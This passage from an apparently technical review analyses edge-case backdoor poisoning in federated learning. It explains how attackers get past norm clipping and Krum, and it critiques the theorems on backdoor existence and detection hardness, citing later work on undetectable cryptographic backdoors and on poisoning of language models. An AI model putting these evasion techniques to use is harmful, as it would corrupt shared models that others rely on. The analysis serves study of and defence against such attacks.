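Wang and colleagues then tested clipping on CIFAR-10, EMNIST and the tweets, again with one attacker every ten rounds. They set the limit at 2 for the two image tasks and 1.5 for the tweets. Both attacks that train inside a ball got past the clipping. The published curves for CIFAR-10 and the tweets average three runs.

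The attack that used only poisoned data also got through, even though its updates tended to be long. Clipping slowed the attack, but the attacker could add a piece of the backdoor in each round it joined. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, for example, the attacker has about 50 turns in 500 rounds. If all clients counted equally, each turn could move the global model by up to 0.2, and 50 such moves in the same direction would add up to 10, five times the limit on a single update. Honest training will undo some of this, but none of the honest data directly contradicts the label "truck" for a Southwest plane.

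The attacker may have had a further advantage because, as Dao and colleagues point out, these experiments weight each client's update by its number of training images. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, divided among 200 clients, average 250 each. An attacker who trained on all 784 plane pictures would have about a quarter of the total weight among ten clients, instead of a tenth. With equal weights, the attack would probably take longer.

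The EMNIST test allows the closest comparison with the work of Sun and colleagues, who used the same numbers of clients and also tried to make the model read certain sevens as ones. Their limit of 3 largely stopped an attacker who took part in every round. Wang and colleagues set a tighter limit of 2 and let the attacker take part in only one round in ten, yet they report that their ball-constrained attacks got past every defence they tried.

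The obvious difference between the two experiments is that honest clients in 2019 could have held correctly labelled sevens by the same writers, while in 2020 only the attacker had sevens from Swedish church records. This supports the view that rarity matters more than the total change the attacker is allowed to make. However, the comparison is not controlled. Sun and colleagues gave each client the digits of one real writer, while Wang and colleagues mixed the writers and split the digits artificially, and the two groups may have trained their networks differently. A limit of 2 may not have been equally strict in both experiments.

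### Mixing ordinary and target examples

The attacker also has to decide how much ordinary data to include in its training set. Wang and colleagues varied the share on CIFAR-10 and found that the backdoor was weak both when the set had too few plane pictures and when it had only plane pictures.

"Attack of the Tails" reports that all its attacks perform well as long as more than half of the attacker's data consists of target examples. That is evidently not a minimum, because in the paper's digit task the attacker had 66 ARDIS sevens and 100 ordinary EMNIST digits, so only 40 per cent of the data were target examples.

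In the preprint's appendix, Wang and colleagues report with some surprise that a pure target set worked slightly better than a mixture in one task, and they guess that this particular backdoor was easy to insert. The text names the CIFAR-10 task, but the accompanying graphs are for the digits and the tweets, so it is unclear which backdoor they mean. They also give a reason for mixing that applies in either case. A pure target set moves the weights far from the global model, which makes defences that look for unusual updates more likely to reject the result.

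### Larger networks learn the backdoor more easily

Sun and colleagues left open whether backdoors depend on the spare capacity of large networks. Wang and colleagues tested this by running the data-poisoning attack on networks of different sizes, with one attacker every ten rounds.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used VGG-9 with its convolutional layers at half, standard and double width. In most of these layers, the number of weights is proportional to the layer's width times the previous layer's width, so doubling the width throughout quadruples the number of weights. The third layer has 73,728 weights at half width, 294,912 (128 × 256 × 9) at standard width and 1,179,648 at double width. The backdoor was easiest to insert in the widest network and hardest in the narrowest.

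For the tweets, they varied the length of the vectors the LSTM uses to represent words and its internal state, testing 25, 50, 100 and 200. With a vocabulary of 135,071 words, the table of word vectors alone has about 27 million weights at length 200 and 3.4 million at length 25. The backdoor was easy to insert at lengths of 100 and above, and harder below that.

The smaller networks were also less accurate on their main tasks, which is a drawback of using them as a defence and makes the experiment hard to interpret. A small network might resist a backdoor because it has less spare capacity for the backdoor to occupy. But a small network also learns everything less well, so it might fail to learn the Southwest planes for the same reason that it misclassifies more of the ordinary pictures. Separating the two explanations would require a smaller network that matches the larger one on the main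 task and still resists the backdoor, which the experiments do not include.

### Where the attack fails

Poisoned data alone did not work against Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. It also failed against Multi-Krum, which keeps several such updates, except in the tweet task. Wang and colleagues attribute these failures to the attacker's minimal access to the system, which leaves it unable to shorten its update, so the update stands out. They suggest that an attacker might do better if it designed the poisoned data to produce a more targeted update, but they did not test this.

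They also say they do not claim to beat every possible defence, and they leave open whether any defence could stop their attacks. *FLAME*, a later candidate, discards updates that point in unusual directions, clips the rest to the median length and adds noise. The reductions to 4.0 and 0.5 per cent came with lower accuracy on the main task, which was 79.3 per cent instead of 84.3 under the basic attack and 65.1 instead of 68.8 under the ball-constrained one.

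## Does stopping backdoors require solving adversarial examples?

Because no experiment can show that every future defence will fail, Wang and colleagues also looked for a general argument. Their first theorem connects backdoors with adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that fool an unaltered model. They conclude from it that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. If they are right, neither clipping nor a better aggregation rule can be a complete defence until someone solves the problem of adversarial examples.

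The mathematics is correct apart from one misprinted formula, but it does not support such a strong conclusion. The theorem shows that harmful weights exist near the current ones, while a defence only has to prevent training from reaching them.

### What the theorem says

The theorem covers fully connected networks, in which each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights and then replaces negative results with zero (the ReLU function). Let $D$ be a list of ordinary examples that the network classifies correctly, and let $D_{\text{edge}}$ be the attacker's target inputs, each paired with the label the attacker wants. Suppose the attacker could get each of these labels from the current network by adding a small vector, of length less than $\varepsilon$, to the input. (This $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the privacy measure.) Then, under one condition, changing the weights of a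 single layer can make the network give the attacker's labels on the unmodified target inputs while keeping its answers on everything in $D$.

The theorem also bounds the size of this change. Write $W_l$ for the layer's present weights and $W'_l$ for the altered ones. Let $h(x)$ be the vector that reaches the layer when the input is $x$, and let $e(x)$ be the shift in that vector when the adversarial version replaces $x$. Then

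$$\max_{x \in D_{\text{edge}},\ x' \in D} \frac{\|W_l\, e(x)\|}{\|h(x) - h(x')\|} \ \le\ \|W'_l - W_l\| \ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon \sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho}$$

The theorem assumes that every layer's weight matrix has norm 1 or less, where the norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector of length 1. The number $\rho$ measures how distinct the examples' representations are at the layer.

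### Deriving the upper bound

An adversarial example shows the attacker what the layer should produce. When the altered input passes through the network, layer $l$ outputs $W_l(h(x) + e(x))$, and the later layers turn this into the attacker's label. They would do the same if altered weights had produced that output from the original input. The attacker therefore wants weights $W'_l$ for which

$$W'_l\, h(x) = W_l\, h(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in D$$

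$$W'_l\, h(x) = W_l\,\big(h(x) + e(x)\big) \quad \text{for every } x \in D_{\text{edge}}$$

Let $\Delta = W'_l - W_l$ be the change in the weights. Subtracting $W_l\,h(x)$ from both sides leaves $\Delta\, h(x) = 0$ for ordinary inputs and $\Delta\, h(x) = W_l\, e(x)$ for target inputs.

To solve all these equations together, stack the vectors $h(x)$ as the rows of a matrix $H$, one row per example. Make a second matrix $E$ with a column $e(x)$ for each target input and a column of zeros for each ordinary one. The equations become $\Delta H^\top = W_l E$. Many matrices $\Delta$ may satisfy this, and the smallest is

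$$\Delta = W_l\, E\, (H H^\top)^{-1} H$$

Multiplying both sides on the right by $H^\top$ confirms the formula. It requires $HH^\top$ to be invertible, which is the theorem's condition. This holds when no row of $H$ is a linear combination of the others.

The norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, so the upper bound comes from bounding each factor. By assumption, $W_l$ and the earlier layers each have norm at most 1. ReLU never moves two vectors further apart, so an input change smaller than $\varepsilon$ is still smaller than $\varepsilon$ when it reaches layer $l$. $E$ contains $|D_{\text{edge}}|$ such changes, so its norm is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}$. The remaining factor, $(HH^\top)^{-1}H$, has norm $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of $H$.

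The quantity $\rho$ is the length of the shortest vector that can be made by combining the rows of $H$ with coefficients whose squares add up to 1. If two examples give the layer almost identical inputs, the difference between their rows is close to zero, so $\rho$ is also close to zero and the bound is very large. The bound also grows with the square root of the number of targets, so for the 784 training pictures of Southwest planes it would be $28\varepsilon/\rho$.

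A server clips the Euclidean length of an update (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which can be larger than the matrix norm used here. The upper bound also holds for the Euclidean length, because the proof uses that length for $E$.

### Deriving the lower bound

Take one target input $x$ and one ordinary input $x'$. Subtracting the equation for $x'$ from the equation for $x$ gives

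$$\Delta\,\big(h(x) - h(x')\big) = W_l\, e(x)$$

The matrix $\Delta$ can stretch the difference between the two vectors by a factor of at most $\|\Delta\|$. So $\|\Delta\|$ is at least $\|W_l\, e(x)\|$ divided by the distance between $h(x)$ and $h(x')$, and the pair with the largest ratio gives the strongest lower bound.

The numerator in the printed theorem is the layer's whole output on the adversarial example, $W_l(h(x) + e(x))$, but the proof in Wang and colleagues' appendix yields only the shift, $W_l\, e(x)$. The whole output can be many times larger than the shift, and the printed formula then gives a much larger change than the attacker needs.

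Wang and colleagues take the lower bound as a reason to attack rare inputs. If a target and some ordinary input are nearly identical when they reach the layer, the denominator is close to zero and the weights have to change a lot. The preprint limits this claim to the construction in the proof, which is the safer reading because an attacker could also change several layers at once or accept any output that leads to the desired label.

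### An example with two weights

Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and an ordinary example reaches it as the vector (1, 0). The attacker wants to raise the output for a target input by 0.1 without changing the ordinary example's output. The attacker must leave the first weight alone, because any change to it would change the ordinary example's output by the same amount, but can change the second weight freely, because the ordinary example multiplies it by zero.

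If the target is at right angles to the ordinary example, it reaches the layer as (0, 1), and raising the second weight by 0.1 is enough. If the target is instead only about six degrees from the ordinary example (a cosine of 0.995), it reaches the layer as roughly (0.995, 0.1). Only a tenth of the change in the second weight then reaches the output, so the attacker has to raise that weight by about 1.0.

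| | Target at right angles | Target with cosine 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the ordinary example | 1.41 | 0.10 |
| $\rho$ | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Lower bound | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Change needed | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Upper bound | 0.10 | 1.41 |

The bounds in the table assume that the layer's weights have norm 1 and that $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The example also shows the misprint in the formula. If the current weights are (0, 1), the right-angled target produces an output of 1.0 and its adversarial version produces 1.1. The printed formula would then give a minimum change of 1.1/1.41 = 0.78, but a change of 0.1 is enough.

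A norm bound affects the two targets differently. With a limit of 2, one attacker among ten equal clients can shift the model by up to 0.2 per round, which is twice what the right-angled target requires. The other target would take at least five rounds, even if honest training undid none of the attacker's work between rounds.

Honest training may undo very little of the backdoor. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the activation it multiplies, and in ordinary examples of the form (1, 0), the second weight multiplies zero. Honest clients who hold only such examples therefore never correct that weight, which fits the finding that backdoors last longer when no honest client holds examples of the target. In a deeper network, the backdoor is less isolated from honest training, because honest clients also train the earlier layers, which changes the activations.

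When there are many ordinary examples, how hard it is to change a layer to misclassify a single target depends on how much of the target's activation vector can't be formed by combining theirs. A photograph can be rare and still have little of this component. If a Southwest plane's activation vector is close to a combination of those for other planes and blue sky, changing the layer to misclassify it will be hard, even if photographs of Southwest planes are rare.

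### How many examples the theorem can cover

The matrix $HH^\top$ can have an inverse only if the total number of ordinary and target examples is at most the number of inputs to the layer. Wang and colleagues used VGG-9 for CIFAR-10. Its one fully connected layer has 512 inputs, so the theorem can cover at most 512 examples when applied to that layer. The attacker's 784 plane pictures alone exceed this limit, as do CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

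The other eight layers are convolutional, so the theorem as stated does not apply to them. Even if it did, none of them receives more than 16,384 numbers per picture.

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Wang and colleagues wrote that activations in neural networks tend to be highly correlated, so the condition might fail in practice and leave the upper bound vacuous. In response, the researchers tested the condition on 1,000 randomly chosen images, using a fully connected network 2,000 units wide, trained on MNIST. The raw pixels had rank 574, meaning that only 574 of the images were linearly independent. After the first layer the rank was 1,000, so the condition held.

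This fairly answers the worry about correlation, since the layer separated images whose pixels were not independent. But 1,000 images is half the layer's width and a sixtieth of the MNIST training set. With 2,001 images, more than the layer's width, the condition would have failed on any data. The researchers also reported only the rank, while the bound depends on $\rho$, which can be tiny even when the rank is full. Protecting another example can lower $\rho$ but never raise it, so the bound tends to get looser as more examples are protected.

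A short list is a problem because the theorem guarantees nothing about inputs outside it. In the two-weight example, suppose the ordinary input (0.8, 0.6) is not in $D$. Raising the second weight by 0.1 moves its output by 0.06, which may not matter. Raising the weight by 1.0 moves the output by 0.6, six times the shift that the attacker wanted on the target. The proof therefore does not show that this backdoor leaves ordinary behaviour intact, which a backdoor is supposed to do.

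### Spare directions

Correlated activations weaken the theorem without making the model safer. Suppose a thousand ordinary examples all have activations that are multiples of (1, 0). The theorem's condition fails badly, but the attacker can still raise the second weight by 0.1 and get a target at right angles to the ordinary activations misclassified. The attacker needs a direction that ordinary data don't use, and correlated data leave more of these directions.

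Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, built a theory of backdoors around such directions. Their learner chooses a classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on a single pooled data set. The attacker adds examples that carry a patch and a false label. If the clean data occupy only some of the available dimensions, and the patch is perpendicular to all of them, enough patched examples will plant the backdoor in a linear classifier with high probability. The number required does not grow with the amount of clean data, so the poisoned share of a large data set can be tiny. When there are many more dimensions than the data use, a patch in a random direction also works, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the data.

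This result is stronger than Theorem 1 in that Manoj and Blum prove that training on the poisoned data produces the backdoor, whereas Wang and colleagues prove only that backdoored weights exist. But Manoj and Blum's setting is much simpler, with no averaging and no honest clients whose updates counteract the attack.

Under the same theory, backdoors are impossible in some cases. Manoj and Blum define memorization capacity as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs to which a type of model can give arbitrary labels while still classifying real data correctly. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates the main results. An attacker can plant $k$ backdoors at once if the capacity on patched inputs is at least $k$, and none if it is zero. This condition does not involve adversarial examples, and it is consistent with the finding that wider networks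 learned the Southwest backdoor more easily.

Manoj and Blum find a connection with adversarial robustness that helps the defender. They show that, under certain assumptions, adversarial training (training a model on adversarially altered inputs) either reveals that a data set contains patched examples or produces a classifier that resists the backdoor.

A simpler result of theirs shows how a defender might detect the poison. Suppose a linear classifier can keep every clean example at least a distance $\gamma$ from its decision boundary. Two examples with opposite labels must then be at least $2\gamma$ apart. Adding a patch of length $\gamma$ or less and a false label creates examples that are too close to clean ones of the opposite label. With enough of them in the data, no classifier can stay at least $\gamma$ from every example, so a defender who cannot find one has reason to suspect poisoning.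 This test would miss an edge-case backdoor, because a photograph of a Southwest plane is not a slightly altered copy of anything in CIFAR-10.

### From nearby weights to a working attack

Even where the theorem's condition holds, it does not follow that stopping backdoors is at least as hard as stopping adversarial examples. A company could train a classifier on its own verified photographs and accept no outside updates. The classifier would almost certainly have adversarial examples, and there may be backdoored weights very close to its own. But nobody could move the classifier to those weights, so the company would have prevented backdoors without making any progress on adversarial examples.

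A federated system is more exposed, but its defences work in the same way, by limiting the changes an attacker can make to the model or by counteracting them afterwards. The attacker also has less information than the proof assumes. The equations for $\Delta$ use the activations of every example in $D$, which in federated learning is the combined data of all the clients. An attacker sees only its own share and must rely on it resembling the rest. The change must then get through averaging and clipping, and honest clients keep training the model afterwards.

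These obstacles are sometimes small. In plain federated averaging, an attacker who can scale its update can move a nearly finished model almost anywhere in a single round. The attack then mainly needs harmful weights to exist, and according to the theorem, they may be close by. Wang and colleagues prove their result for any kind of model poisoning, so they do not claim that it describes how averaged training behaves, which they address separately in their experiments.

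The paper's abstract says that robustness to backdoors implies robustness to adversarial examples. After the theorem, the paper makes the narrower claim that nobody can resolve the "intrinsic existence" of backdoors in a model without first resolving adversarial examples. This narrower claim is close to what the proof supports, and it is easier to reconcile with the paper's statement that a successful defence may yet exist.

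They also say that certifying a model against backdoors is at least as hard as certifying it against adversarial examples. This is true of one kind of certificate. Suppose a server could guarantee that no weights within a distance $r$ of layer $l$'s current weights contain a backdoor for a particular target input. Then, by the upper bound, no change to that input smaller than $r\rho$ could produce the attacker's label. The resulting guarantee for the input may be weak. With $r = 0.2$ and the $\rho$ of 0.07 from the two-weight example, it rules out only changes smaller than 0.014. A different certificate would guarantee that a given number of attackers cannot bring the trained model to weights that contain a backdoor, but Theorem 1 does not show how hard that would be.

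### Adversarial robustness in 2025 and 2026

Wang and colleagues called adversarial examples a major open problem in 2020, and the problem is still open. In *Position*, a 2025 critique of research on attacks against machine learning, Rando, Zhang and colleagues describe even robustness to small, bounded changes as "largely unsolved to this day". They regard this as a toy problem, much easier to define and measure than attacks on large language models.

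Adversarial examples are far from solved on small photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the models on RobustBench, a public ranking that tests classifiers with a standard set of four attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, but only 75.28 per cent when the attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The 98 models in that category averaged 53.44 per cent under attack. Theorem 1 measures changes by Euclidean length. When that length was limited to 0.5, 20 models averaged 76.36 per cent.

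Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary inputs. Bunzel could match 41 models in the first category with conventionally trained networks of exactly the same design, and the robust models were about eight percentage points less accurate on average. The networks that Wang and colleagues attacked had only conventional training, so it is safe to assume that adversarial examples exist for them, as the theorem requires.

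Solving adversarial examples would not remove backdoors, though. The derivation uses an adversarial example only to find an output that the later layers will turn into "truck", and an ordinary picture of a truck also supplies one. The attacker can require the layer to produce, for a Southwest plane, the output it now produces for that truck. The equations have the same form and are solvable under the same condition. The only difference is that the required shift is larger. In the two-weight example, if the output had to rise by 1.0 instead of 0.1, the right-angled target would need a weight change of 1.0. Under the same limit as before, an attacker could still make that change in five rounds if honest training did not change the second weight.

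## Is finding a backdoor computationally intractable?

A defender who cannot keep a backdoor out of a model might still find it afterwards. Wang and colleagues offer two propositions to show that this is also hard. Proposition 1 is that checking a network for backdoors is NP-hard, so no fast method can work in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. This is correct, but no defender has to solve that problem. Proposition 2 is that a gradient-guided search will miss a backdoor on sufficiently rare inputs. The preprint's proof of this has an error, but a small change fixes it. Later theoretical results are stronger, though their assumptions often fit rare inputs badly.

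### From a logic puzzle to a network

In Proposition 1, the defender has a ReLU network $f$ and a labelling function $g$ that gives the correct label for every input. The defender wants to know whether $f$ and $g$ differ anywhere on $[0,1]^n$, the set of inputs made of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, such as pixel brightnesses.

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three terms joined by "or", and each term is a variable or its negation. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values for the variables satisfies every clause. Wang and colleagues turn any such formula into a network that outputs zero everywhere unless the formula has a solution. They take $g$ to be a network whose weights are all zero, so the two networks differ on some input exactly when the formula has a solution.

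Take a formula with two clauses:

$$(a \text{ or } b \text{ or } c) \ \text{ and } \ (\text{not } a \text{ or not } b \text{ or not } c)$$

The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. From each input $x$, the first layer computes $\max(2x-1, 0)$ to stand for the variable and $\max(1-2x, 0)$ to stand for its negation. An input of 1 gives 1 and 0, an input of 0 gives 0 and 1, and an input of 0.5 gives zero for both. The network then adds up the three terms in each clause and caps the sum at 1, which takes two more ReLU units. If the capped sums are $s_1, \dots, s_m$ for $m$ clauses, the output is

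$$f(x) = \max(s_1 + \dots + s_m - m + 1,\ 0)$$

| Input $(a, b, c)$ | First clause | Second clause | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The inputs in the last row are neither true (1) nor false (0). The proof has to show that such inputs can't produce a positive output when the formula has no solution. It does this by rounding inputs of 0.5 or more up to 1 and the rest down to 0. Rounding an input raises one of its two terms or leaves it unchanged, and keeps the other at zero, so the output never falls. Here (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) becomes (1, 0, 1), and the output rises from 0.4 to 1. Once every input is 0 or 1, the output is a whole number, and it can be positive only if every clause scores 1. Rounding any input that has a positive output therefore gives a solution to the formula.

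A formula without a solution gives a network that is zero everywhere. For example, there are eight ways to place the negations in a clause with three variables. If the formula contains all eight clauses, every assignment of true and false satisfies seven and violates one, so the output is max(7 − 8 + 1, 0) = 0.

Building the network takes little time, so a fast test for differences between $f$ and $g$ would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Wang and colleagues say the idea is not new and the proposition may already have been known.

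### Why a defender can avoid the hard problem

NP-hardness describes the worst case. The networks in the proof encode logic puzzles, and nothing suggests that training on photographs produces networks like them. Proposition 1 therefore does not rule out a method that finds backdoors in nearly every trained network.

The defender in the proposition also has the correct labelling function. Anyone with a fast function that labelled every photograph correctly would not need the trained network. A real defender has at most a limited set of labelled examples, and the proposition does not cover what the defender can learn from them.

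Exact equality is also a much stricter test than a defender needs. The CIFAR-10 classifier in the Southwest experiment had an accuracy of 77.68 per cent before the attack, so it already mislabelled more than a fifth of the test images. A test for exact equality with the correct labels would reject that model and every other unattacked one. A useful test would have to distinguish planted errors from ordinary ones.

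Finally, only the search for an input where the two functions differ is hard. A defender who has both functions can immediately run them on a given photograph and compare the answers. A defender who checks each input as it arrives therefore never has to search the whole input space.

### A misplaced threshold

Proposition 2 assumes that data are uniform on $[0,1]^n$, meaning that each of the $n$ numbers is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Write $A(x)$ for the average of the numbers in $x$. The proof compares two networks with one neuron each:

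$$f(x) = \max(A(x) - 1,\ 0) \qquad g(x) = \max\left(A(x) - \tfrac{1}{2},\ 0\right)$$

The average never exceeds 1, so $f$ is zero on every input. The function $g$ is positive only where the average exceeds 1/2. Everywhere else, both functions and their gradients are zero, so a search that starts there has no information about which way to move. The July 2020 preprint bounds the probability that the average is at least 1/2 by $e^{-n/2}$.

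That is wrong. By symmetry, the average of $n$ uniform numbers between 0 and 1 is above 1/2 as often as below it, so the region has probability 1/2 for every $n$. A defender who tried random inputs would land in it about half the time.

The slip is in the use of Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often an average strays from its expected value:

$$P\left(A(x) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} + t\right) \le e^{-2nt^2}$$

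The preprint's figure of $e^{-n/2}$ corresponds to $t = 1/2$, meaning inputs whose average is 1. The proof's region has $t = 0$, where the inequality gives only the trivial bound of 1.

Raising the threshold in $g$ from 1/2 to 3/4 fixes the proof. Then $t = 1/4$, and the probability is at most $e^{-n/8}$, or about 4 in a million for $n = 100$. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 numbers, the bound is about $10^{-167}$. The two networks still differ, for example by 1/4 on the all-ones input.

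The preprint by Wang and colleagues refers to regions of "exponentially low" measure, which the NeurIPS version changes to "vanishingly small". Its main text does not show whether they corrected the calculation, because it leaves the proof to an appendix and the new wording fits the faulty threshold no better than the old.

The 3-SAT construction gives another example, which needs no correction. If a formula with 100 variables has exactly one solution, the network's output can be positive only on inputs that round to that solution, and these make up at most $2^{-100}$ of the cube.

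The repaired proposition still covers only a narrow kind of search, one that starts from random inputs and uses only the network's output and its gradient. A defender who can read the weights can compute the neuron's sum before the ReLU sets negative values to zero. The gradient of that sum points towards brighter inputs everywhere in the cube, so following it leads to the hidden region. Testing a single all-white image would also reveal the difference.

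### How rare the targets really are

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Wang and colleagues asked how strong the assumption of uniform data is. For photographs it is very strong. A uniformly random picture looks like television static, and because its pixels are independent, its average brightness is almost always close to one half. In a real photograph, neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, and a picture of a snowfield or a plane against a white sky can easily have an average brightness above 3/4. The region with probability at most $10^{-167}$ under uniform data contains many ordinary photographs.

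Photographs of Southwest planes are also far too common for the proposition to apply. The researchers found more than 200 with an image search, which would be impossible if the probability of such pictures were exponentially small.

The targets of an edge-case backdoor cannot be that rare if it is to do harm, because they are unaltered inputs that somebody has to come across. Suppose one photograph in a million shows the target. A defender who tested three million random photographs would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that does. But a classifier with an accuracy of 77.68 per cent would also get about 670,000 of those photographs wrong for ordinary reasons, so the defender could not easily tell which errors came from the backdoor.

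### No detector works against every attack

A more realistic defender has no labelling function and has to judge from data. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) treats detection as a statistical test. A coin toss decides whether a model's training data are clean or partly backdoored, and the detector has to determine which. Its error rate must be at or below some level $\alpha$ for every pair of clean and backdoored distributions whose total variation distance is at least $1 - \beta$. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

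If there are infinitely many possible examples, no detector can guarantee anything better than a guess. This holds even for one that sees all the training data and knows the clean distribution exactly. If the number of possible examples is finite, say $K$, then the size $N$ of the training set has to satisfy

$$N \ge -\frac{L}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{L^2}{4} + (\beta K - 1)\,L} \qquad \text{with } L = \ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}$$

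A simple case shows why detection is difficult. Suppose clean examples are drawn uniformly from a million possibilities, and backdoored ones uniformly from a secret list of 10,000 of these. The distance between the two distributions is 0.99, but a detector that knows the clean distribution and not the list cannot tell them apart until examples start to repeat. For an error rate of 5 per cent, the formula requires at least 151 training examples, which is easy to achieve. With the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, black-and-white images of 8 by 8 pixels require about 650 million. For colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 format, the required number has about 3,700 digits.

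According to the theorem, every detector fails against some attack. A detector can still work well against a particular kind of attack, and Pichler and colleagues point out that many published ones do. They conclude that a detector has to rely on some assumption about the attacker.

The bound disappears when clean and backdoored data never overlap, because then $\beta = 0$ and a detector that knows the clean distribution can succeed. Edge-case poisoning resembles this case. Honest data would almost never include a Southwest plane labelled "truck", so a defender who knew the right label for every rare input could spot the poison immediately, but real defenders don't know all of these labels.

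Pichler and colleagues also found that almost all published defences had been tested only on backdoored models, without measuring false alarms on clean ones. A detector that flagged every model as backdoored would get a perfect score on such a test.

### Backdoors hidden with cryptography

An attacker who does all the training can hide a backdoor much better. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits.

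One of their constructions uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a small circuit to the classifier that reads some digits of each application as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the circuit overrides the normal decision. The construction works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This is far stronger than Proposition 2, which covers only gradient search. Someone who reads the code could still notice the signature-checking circuit, so the backdoor's existence is hidden only from people limited to querying the model.

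Another construction hides the backdoor even from people who can read the weights. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, where the first layer's weights are random and fixed and only the output layer is trained. The company draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. Distinguishing these weights from properly random ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which much of post-quantum cryptography relies on. The bank could inspect the weights, the training data and the random numbers and still not know whether the network has a backdoor. A similar construction for ReLU networks relies instead on the assumed hardness of finding sparse patterns in noisy data.

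Both kinds of backdoor need someone to alter the input at least slightly, so these theorems do not cover an unaltered photograph of a Southwest plane. The version that hides in the weights also requires the attacker to control the random numbers, and the bank can prevent it by supplying them itself. The 2022 paper suggests that an attacker who only poisons data probably cannot hide a backdoor this well.

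Kaneko (2026) has since proved a version of that suggestion in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Every backdoor has a rule that determines which inputs trigger it. If the rule enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples, then the training procedure is a way of learning the rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and get a model that recognises the triggers equally well. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

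Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When learning the rule meant solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard, neither did better than chance.

The theorem allows the attacker to run the training, so besides plain data poisoning it would also cover an attacker who keeps the weights inside a ball or scales up the update, as long as the choice of target affects only the labels. It does not cover an attacker who writes a secret directly into the weights.

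But the defender in the theorem has a representative sample of inputs, each marked as a trigger or not. Kaneko acknowledges that an attacker can make such a sample hard to get by choosing sparse triggers, and edge-case attacks do this. Anyone given the 784 poisoned plane pictures could train a network to recognise Southwest planes, but the defender doesn't know to look for them.

### Checking inputs as they arrive

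A defender who examines each input when it arrives does not need to know the target in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this approach as a game with four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original classifier $f$.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored classifier $f^*$ of the same type. It must disagree with $f$ on $x^*$, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
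4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if and only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the type of classifier. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs to which such classifiers can give every possible combination of two labels.

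The defender can win by training replacements for the suspect classifier. The defender labels a batch of random inputs with the suspect classifier, trains a new classifier on them and compares the two on the input in question. The defender repeats this many times with fresh batches and goes with the majority result. For example, linear classifiers with 512 yes-or-no features and an adjustable threshold have $d = 513$. Suppose the attacker may change one answer in a million and the defender uses batches of 200,000 inputs. At most a fifth of the batches will contain an answer the attacker changed, and an ideal learner gets at most 513/200,000, or about 0.26 per cent, of new inputs wrong. With enough batches, the defender wins about 99 per cent of the time.

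When computing time is limited, the strategy still works for any type of classifier that a fast algorithm can learn. Decision trees allow an even faster check if inputs are uniformly distributed. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to involve a leaf deep in the tree, which ordinary inputs seldom reach, so the defender only has to check how deep the input goes. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no fast defence for circuits in general. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same size and behaviour.

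Step 2 separates this game from an edge-case attack. Christiano and colleagues have the trigger picked at random because an attacker who could choose it would find it too easy to insert an undetectable backdoor. In an edge-case attack, the attacker does choose the target, and chooses it for its rarity. The voting strategy might still catch the Southwest backdoor, since classifiers trained afresh on mostly ordinary pictures would probably label a Southwest plane as a plane. But the guarantee on the new classifiers covers only average inputs. They may well be wrong about unusual ones, and the defender would then raise false alarms over rare pictures that a clean model had labelled correctly.

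The impossibility result for circuits extends to attackers who choose their own trigger, because they could choose it at random. But it assumes the attacker can write an obfuscated program into the model, which is a much stronger ability than training it on mislabelled images of planes.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

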